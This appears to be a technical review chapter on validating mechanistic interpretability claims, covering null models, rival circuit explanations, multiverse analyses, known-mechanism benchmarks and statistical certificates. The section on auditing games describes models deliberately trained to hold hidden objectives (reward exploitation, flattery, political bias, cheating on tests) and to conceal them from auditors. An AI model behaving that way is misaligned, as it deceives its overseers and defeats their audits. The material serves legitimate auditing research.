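Any kind of interpretation can be checked by running the same analysis on a system that can't contain the claimed mechanism, as in the comparison of SAEs with partly random dictionaries. If the analysis still finds the mechanism, finding it in a trained network is weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects failures of this kind for most of the field's methods. The name comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

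The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. *The Dead Salmons* gave 300 film-review sentences to a copy of BERT with random weights and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, as we should expect, since about 10 of every 200 unrelated directions will. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. But other problems are harder to correct, and the paper separates four:

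- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on running many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Rotations fail in this way on a variable stored as a vector's magnitude.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence doesn't single one out.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures one thing and claims another. Someone might train a probe (a simple classifier) to read a sentence's sentiment from the activations, then claim that the network computes sentiment.

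More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. Neither resolves non-identifiability, because when rival explanations all fit the data, a larger sample only confirms that they fit.

### Running a null model

The researcher picks a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and computes it for the real network. They then repeat the whole analysis on a number of null models, including any search for the best layer or direction. The p-value is:

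p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null models)

If 3 of 100 null models match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual threshold.

*The Dead Salmons* applied this test to probes for sentiment in the trained version of BERT. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, although the advantage grew in later layers. This is probably because each word keeps its own vector even in an untrained model, so the average over a sentence reveals whether it contains a word like "awful". The same property let SAEs find features in untrained models. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In layers where a probe doesn't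 beat the random copies, its success is no evidence that BERT computed the information, though those layers may still contain it.

The choice of null model determines what a success means. The paper lists several kinds, which can be matched to questions as follows.

| Null model | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| Same activations, shuffled labels | The activations carry some information about the labels |
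| Same architecture, all weights random | The result depends on training |
| Trained token vectors, random layers | The layers add something to what the token vectors already contain |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | The result depends on what that block learned |
| A checkpoint from partway through training | The result depends on later training |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |

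Some combinations are useless. A random rotation preserves everything a linear probe can read, so it can't serve as a null model for one.

A third experiment kept the token vectors and randomised the layers. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and this fell to 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although the gap was about 25 standard deviations by the final layers. The model evidently learns something about geography in its layers, but most of the information the probe uses is already in the token vectors, which a p-value alone would not show.

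Comparison with a random network is also a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. Passing it rules out the explanation that training was irrelevant, but doesn't rule out any rival account of what training produced.

### When several explanations pass every test

*The Dead Salmons* shows how rival circuits can pass the same test, using a network with two internal parts, A and B. Each part copies the input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If researchers score circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, A alone and B alone both reproduce the network's output.

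| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 0, A forced to 1 | *x* = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Faithfulness depends only on the first two columns, where all three circuits are perfect. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the right answer and leaves a tie between A and B, which no measure of simplicity could break because the two parts are mirror images. The interventions in the last two columns do identify the right circuit. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

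Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two common strategies for explaining the network.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 536 such labelings on average, for a total of 45,543. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the depth they allowed. They tested only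 two of these and found both in the network, in a total of 159 alignments that each had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

These totals need careful interpretation because two alignments count as different even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has few cases to match. But the basic result doesn't depend on the exact count. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many small networks, including ones trained on other logic gates, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and less than 2% had exactly one alignment.

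It is unclear whether this problem gets better or worse in larger models. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and of alignments from 8 to 3,700. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much wider than these networks and also do far more tasks, so the first effect would increase the number of interpretations and the second would reduce it. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

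### Testing published circuits

Wang and colleagues chose the 1% threshold in their minimality test by judgement. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced such thresholds with three statistical tests.

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts. It fails if the evidence shows that the share is outside 40% to 60%.
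- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. The circuit fails if the scores of what remains still depend on the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it. The circuit fails if at least one connection has no more effect than these irrelevant ones usually do.

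Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs did well, which is evidence that the tests work. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Docstring circuit passed the minimality test. Both came from toy transformers. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, did not make either circuit less faithful.

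Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the test detects no significant problem, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

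Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But when the replacement values came from similar prompts, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

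### Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

Researchers can use a null model to check whether an analysis would find a mechanism where there is none. In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, they repeat a study with every combination of defensible choices and report how much the results vary, to check whether other competent researchers would have reached the same conclusion.

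Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated the circuit analysis for IOI in GPT-2 small while varying the search method, the replacement values, the corrupted prompts, the measure, the threshold for circuit size, the version of the prompts and the random seed. He took every option from published software and fixed the plan before the main run. A program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and how many components it involves. Mahale modelled the claims on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

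One of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. Two analyses chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, that the behaviour lies in early layers and involves many components, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that it lies in late layers and involves few components, came from 28.5%. The median overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either, was 4%.

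Standardising one choice at a time would not solve the problem. With the measure fixed, claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs, and fixing any other choice lowered the disagreement rate by at most about 3 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they pointed to.

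That last figure is an average over circuits of very different sizes. From the counts that Mahale reports, about 53% of the same-size pairs are circuits with just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Another 36% are circuits with 10,000 connections, which always gave the same claim. Few researchers would publish a circuit of either size as an explanation of IOI. For circuits with 50 to 2,000 connections, the claims differed in 43% to 58% of pairs, so the average probably understates the disagreement between circuits that someone might report.

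The circuits are not arbitrary, though. At fixed size, claims from random circuits differed in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 27.5% for the real ones under the same scheme. (Across all sizes the random circuits look more consistent than the real ones, but only because a large random circuit touches every component and so always produces the same claim.)

The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so. The surviving analyses are unbalanced, because 52% of the claims came from one measure, which scores the damage from removing a circuit. That measure rejected almost no circuits, while the other three rejected 63% to 78% of theirs. The claims are also crude. Wang and colleagues' circuit has heads in both early and late layers, so two analyses that each found part of it could produce opposite claims that are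 both partly right.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

If a model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation, repeated searches might find different circuits even though the mechanism is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found good evidence of this in June 2026, two months before Mahale's study. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. They varied only how common the words were and repeated each search three times.

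Pairs of circuits from the same model shared 37% to 79% of their connections on average. Yet the connections found only in circuits for rare words, for example, helped almost as much with common words. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions together performed about as well as the full circuits.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components. The circuits for copying and recall shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one didn't help with the other.

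Mahale anticipated the objection that his circuits might also be one mechanism in different forms. He checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, and chance alone would give about 59.7%, so κ was only 0.015. The author concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

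I don't think this settles it, because the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give, and circuits that can't do the task have no shared successes to detect. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the most accurate circuits, but their agreement above chance depends on a few errors, many of which the replacement values may have caused. The same calculation weakens one result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Its circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, but unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would agree on about 79% to 92%. Its activation swaps between rare and common words worked at least 94% of the time at their best layers, but this isn't decisive either, because those layers were mostly near the end of the model, where the answer may already be settled. Its finding that connections transfer between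 conditions is stronger evidence.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mostly changed the inputs and kept the main method fixed. In Mahale's study, changing the prompts or the seed also made very little difference, and the circuits differed mainly when the method changed. So a shared mechanism may well explain why repeated searches with one method find different circuits, but nobody has shown that it explains the differences between methods. Researchers could test this by running the transfer test on Mahale's circuits to see whether connections found by only one method improve the circuits found by another.

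### Does an interpretation have to be unique?

Realists about mechanisms think that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. To them, the XOR results mean that current tests are too weak and that researchers need evidence that singles out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers should just choose the simplest explanation that fits, since one extra neuron may not be a good reason to reject a different explanation.

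A pragmatist accepts several explanations if each is useful for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons* also favors the pragmatic view, but notes that a realist needs identifiability even more than a pragmatist does.

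A pragmatist still has to say what an explanation is for and test it with the interventions that use requires. In the network with two copies of *x*, the circuit with A alone predicts every ordinary output, but an engineer who disabled A to stop the behaviour would fail because B would still produce it. The explanation is useful for prediction but not for control. In practice, these requirements cover most of what a realist would ask for. The two disagree only when rival explanations predict the same results for every intervention anyone cares about, where only the pragmatist can stop testing.

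### What researchers should report

*The Dead Salmons* proposes a reporting procedure for claims that researchers present as tested, though not for exploratory work. Mahale and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose others that overlap with it. Between them, they would have a researcher report:

- the behaviour and inputs that the claim covers, the kind of explanation allowed, and the measure of fit;
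- how much error remains in the best explanation;
- how the result varies with the seed, the data and the analytic choices, and how many analyses produced nothing;
- which null models the researcher ran, and why those;
- any rival explanations that fit equally well, instead of one picked from among them;
- results on randomly chosen examples and held-out kinds of input, including the failures.

Mahale also proposes a pass mark: a provider could file a claim with a regulator only if at least 80% to 95% of the defensible analyses produced it, depending on how much disagreement the regulator tolerates. His most common claim, at 41.1%, is far below that. An advantage of the rule is that the regulator needn't decide which analysis is right. However, a vague claim such as "the behaviour involves several layers" would pass easily and be useless to the regulator, so the rule also needs to require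 a minimum level of detail.

Many of these checks take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons*, shuffling labels or rotating activations takes one run of the model or less. Repeating a whole circuit search takes much more. The searches for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to stay open to revision. They cite successive explanations of networks trained on group operations, two of which contradicted each other even though both had passed peer review. They propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, negative results and objections to a published claim at any time. The platform would also record which other claims each claim depends on.

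## Testing on known mechanisms and practical tasks

Repeating an analysis can show that an interpretation is fragile, but a stable interpretation can still be wrong. To test correctness more directly, researchers can build a network with a known mechanism and see whether a method recovers it. They can also check whether an interpretation helps with a task that has a measurable result, such as finding a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

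### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of the architecture. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that collects values from other positions becomes an attention head.

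Their main example is the program that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x", which Miller and colleagues later used in their work on ablation. It has two steps:

is_x = 1 if the character is "x", otherwise 0

output = average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr lists the values each variable can take, builds an MLP layer for the first step and an attention head for the second, and arranges them in that order. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the 14 dimensions in this model, 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the output. Anyone with the program therefore knows where every variable is and which connections matter.

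Compiled models look very different from trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a matrix trained to preserve the output and the activations at every layer. The "x" model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

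A compressed sorting model was almost always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original had a separate dimension for each possible position. The source program therefore no longer described the model's computation exactly, although the compression had been designed to preserve that match. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

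### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

To build *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow algorithms chosen in advance. Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The training method uses the interchange intervention as its objective. The researchers decide which part of the network should hold each variable, make the same swap in the network and the algorithm, and penalise the network when the two answers differ. A network can satisfy this objective even if parts outside the intended circuit affect its output. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and the network computes this in the intended part P, while part A adds x and part B subtracts x again. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping P changes the answer from 5 to 17, which matches the algorithm.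 But swapping A alone changes the answer to 9, even though A is not in the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a second penalty:

strictness loss = Σ loss(right answer for the base input, network's answer after swapping a part outside the circuit)

The 16 main models were trained until they passed every swap of both kinds on the validation data. Without the second penalty, parts outside the circuit often affected the output.

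The circuits used as the answer key are still a little uncertain. A part outside the circuit can add the same amount to the output for every input, and swapping its value between inputs would not reveal this. Setting parts outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) did change some answers. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

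The models resemble ordinarily trained ones more than compiled models do. In the plotted example, their weights have a distribution similar to that of an ordinary model. The researchers also ran ACDC, the automated search method, at many thresholds and ablated what it rejected. The resulting accuracies followed those of ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracies did.

### Scoring recovery

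A search method gives each connection an importance score, and the benchmark compares these scores with the known circuit. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals:

AUROC = probability that a random connection in the circuit scores higher than a random connection outside it

Suppose the two connections in a circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and three connections outside it score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each connection in the circuit with each one outside it gives six pairs. The circuit's connection scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

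A high AUROC can hide many errors when the circuit is small. With 10 connections in the circuit and 1,000 outside it, an AUROC of 0.95 means a true connection ranks below 50 false ones on average.

On the 16 main models, ACDC did better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had performed about equally well in earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand. A randomly chosen ACDC score was better than a randomly chosen score from the other method about 74% of the time. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly, but its refinement, EAP-IG, did not differ significantly from ACDC.

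A method may fail on this benchmark because of how the models were trained, and might still work on large models. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method which fails on such small models won't give faithful results on large ones. But they also found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores, and this could explain why the gradient-based methods struggled.

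Success on the benchmark may not carry over to language models either. Each benchmark model runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model runs many at once. Each variable also occupies whole heads or MLP layers, so the benchmark can't test whether a method works when a mechanism cuts across them. Even on these models, Geng and colleagues found that the wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness than the correct one under zero replacement.

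### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets up a broader comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on tasks it can do. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects.

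MIB's first track tests methods for finding circuits. It scores each method on circuits of many sizes, using the two common summaries of the faithfulness curve, which it names CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (0 is best). Both areas span the whole range of sizes, and circuits with less than 5% of the connections make up only about 5% of that range. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method finds faithful circuits small enough for a person to understand.

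The second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as whether to carry a one. The proposed locations are usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy. This track also includes RAVEL, the test that involves editing facts about cities.

Only one column of results in MIB rests on a known mechanism. It reports AUROC for an InterpBench-style model trained to follow an IOI circuit. The rest of the circuit track measures agreement with the full model under ablation. The variable track measures agreement with an algorithm the researchers proposed, so a low score may mean the method failed or the model uses another algorithm. For the carry variable, every method performed at chance on Gemma and had only slight success on Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable.

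EAP-IG did best on circuits overall. On IOI in Llama, its CMD, where lower is better, was 0.01, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Methods that took replacement values from a matched prompt with a different answer also did better than methods that used averages. This held for plain EAP in all 11 combinations of task and trained model. But on the model with the known circuit, averages did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for matched prompts.

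Mueller and colleagues attribute the advantage of matched prompts to the final scoring, which uses them too. In the one column where the correct circuit is known, there is no sign that matched prompts find more accurate circuits, though one small model can't settle the question. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly gave the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, but its AUROC was 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores. This may be partly because the method is so slow that it was run on fewer examples.

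### Sparse autoencoders against raw coordinates

The variable track compared several ways of dividing up an activation. DAS learns directions from the proposed algorithm. Desiderata-based masking uses the algorithm only to select from existing units, which can be SAE features or the raw coordinates of the activation vector ("neurons" in MIB). The table gives the accuracy for Llama, averaged over layers.

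| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Addition: carry | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Cities: country | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |

SAE features did no better than raw coordinates, and often did worse. The gap shrinks if we compare scores from the best layer instead of the average across layers, and on Gemma the two sometimes scored about the same. Mueller and colleagues used published SAEs and tested only variables they had named in advance, a setting that favors supervised methods like DAS. But the raw coordinates, like the SAE features, used supervision only in the selection step.

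### What the shared task changed

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a competition built on MIB, in which four teams entered ten methods. One team averaged the scores of several search methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative.

The gains in CMD were small because the best scores were already close to 0. For example, hybrid averaging lowered CMD from 0.05 to 0.04 on the colour questions in Qwen. The gains in CPR were larger, with hybrid averaging reaching 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the leading version of EAP-IG. But a CPR this far above 1 means that the circuits greatly overshoot the model on average. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, and they did not compare how much compute the methods need. None of the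 entries they tabulate has a score on the model with the known circuit.

In the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. This raised the accuracy for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, while a simpler version left accuracy for the carry variable about the same. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find features the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues proved. The more flexible method uses its extra layers only during training, which lessens this concern, but Arad and colleagues still want controls showing that the model uses these variables. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition.

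### Finding a hidden objective

A benchmark like MIB can't show whether an interpretation is useful. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to discover what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it, then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

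That result shows that auditors can succeed, but the number of winning teams doesn't show which tools helped them. Testing a tool's effect requires repeating the audit with and without it, which people can't do once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents.

*AuditBench* does this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

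The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Ten guesses at common faults such as flattery might sometimes succeed without any investigation, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
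| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

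How successful an SAE appears depends on what it is compared with. The auditor found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with either of two black-box tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle.

The auditor caused some of the failures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, yet the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty also misled the auditor, because the steered models often produced false confessions. *AuditBench* therefore measures a tool together with the agent that uses it, and a better agent might make better use of the same SAE.

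### When black-box methods are enough

White-box tools have done better when the auditor knows roughly what to look for. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests whether an auditor can extract a secret, such as the user's gender, from a model trained not to reveal it. The auditor receives some information about the secret beforehand. On three tests of this kind, the oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) beat the other white-box methods. On two of them, they also matched or beat the best black-box method, which simply had the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

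A white-box tool can also get credit for information that was available without it. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by varying whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and by giving the black-box method the same queries and responses. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. White-box access helped only when a tool isolated the features that determined the decision, which most tools failed to do.

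*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to have clinical biases. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). If that result holds, the success of black-box methods in current benchmarks is weak evidence that they would work on a model whose reasoning leaves the bias out. Interpretability would be most valuable for such models, so a fair test needs to include them.

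### Judging interpretations by their use

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a pragmatic programme in which researchers judge their understanding by measurable tasks and compare each method with the simplest alternative. Barez and colleagues list this as one of six orientations in the field, along with an ambitious one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding. The SAE that exposed the bias against regulation lost its advantage in such a comparison once the alternatives included a good way of prompting.

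The main objection is that a method can be useful for controlling or auditing a model without correctly explaining how the model works. The carry direction in *Parasite Features* could change Llama's sums exactly as predicted, although the model hardly needed that direction to add. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* doesn't explain the mechanism at all. It worked best on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a text resembles how those models learned the behaviour. An auditor who has found a bias this way still doesn't know what triggers it or whether further training would remove it.

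A pragmatist can reply that these are measurable tasks too. If a true account is more useful than a mere way to control the model, it should lead to better predictions on unfamiliar inputs, or to a repair that still works when the prompt changes. The carry direction would probably fail such a task. The known mechanisms in InterpBench are also useful to a pragmatist, because they make it possible to reject methods with little effort before anyone relies on them.

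This reply depends on the tasks resembling real use, and so far that is doubtful. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same criticism of auditing games, and instead measures how much a tool improves an AI agent's predictions. The agent makes predictions with and without the tool about the results of experiments that change a model's prompt. Researchers don't have to implant a behaviour in the model, because they can check the predictions by running the experiments.

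## What statistical certificates and proofs can guarantee

Almost every score discussed so far is an estimate from a sample. If interchange intervention accuracy is 95% on 2,000 swaps, the true accuracy might be 94%, and the estimate is probably too high if the researcher picked the best of many candidate locations. Some recent work replaces such estimates with guarantees. A certificate is a test result that supports a claim with a stated maximum probability of error, while a proof allows no error. Both guarantee something narrower than "this interpretation is correct".

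### How much evidence a claim needs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a finite number of experiments can settle a claim about a mechanism. If a mechanism that would make the claim false would give the same results as the real one in every experiment the researcher can run, no amount of data can certify the claim. Otherwise, the number of experiments needed depends on how hard it is to tell the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false.

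Write θ for the real mechanism, θ′ for a mechanism that would falsify the claim, and w for the share of trials that goes to each type of experiment *a*. The information distance is:

D* = max over w of { min over θ′ of Σ w(a) × KL[results of *a* under θ, results of *a* under θ′] }

The KL divergence is the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′. The inner minimum picks the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, and the outer maximum picks the best mix of experiments, so D* is the evidence per trial in the hardest case. For a maximum error probability of α, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average:

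number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

(The logarithms are natural.) He and his colleagues also prove that, as α gets smaller, the resources needed by the best test approach this bound, even if the researcher knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

Two small networks, one with loops and one without, illustrate D* = 0. After two steps, their outputs depend on the input in exactly the same way, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

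For circuits, their experiment is an interchange intervention on attention heads. In the IOI task, the two prompts are identical except for which name repeats. The researchers replace the outputs of a set of heads at the final word with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt, and count a success if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. The claim is that the set's true success rate μ is above a threshold τ. With one candidate set, the information distance is:

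D* = μ × log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) × log[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)]

For example (my arithmetic, not a result from the paper), take τ = 0.90 and α = 0.05, so that log(1/α) is about 3.0. If the true success rate is 0.95, D* is about 0.0167 and certifying the claim takes at least 180 interventions. If the true rate is 0.91, D* is about 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200 interventions, or 29 times as many for a gap to the threshold one-fifth the size. Close to the threshold, the minimum number of interventions grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

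In the audits that He and colleagues simulated from exact results, real certificates needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of interventions. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time, and certifying that its success rate exceeds 90% took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In another model with the same architecture, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and certifying the equivalent claim took 391. Both models do the task almost perfectly, so their accuracy doesn't predict this difference.

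### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

To certify a success rate above 90%, the researcher computes after each intervention how probable the results so far are under a fixed mixture of possible success rates, and divides this by the highest probability that any rate of 90% or less gives them. When the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, the researcher stops and asserts the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check after every intervention, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

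The usual practice is to run every candidate set on a batch of prompts and check whether the best one clears the threshold. He et al. tried this on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The method accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because the best of a hundred or more candidates often scores highest by chance. Their certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 audits of the same models.

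### "Some set suffices" and "no smaller set suffices"

The simulated audits used tables of results computed in advance, which nobody has for a large model. He and colleagues therefore also ran live audits on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. For each model and task, they searched for candidate sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot. They then registered claims of the form "at most *k* heads suffice", each with a prediction of how much testing it would need, before running the final interventions on new prompts.

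They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, although they had designed the range to contain only 80% of outcomes. They registered only claims that the pilot suggested were true and audited only those they expected to have enough interventions to certify, which makes the high success rate less surprising. The 5% error rate also applies to each claim separately, so the guarantee allows an average of up to 11 false certificates among 223 claims. But every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample of at least 5,000 prompt pairs.

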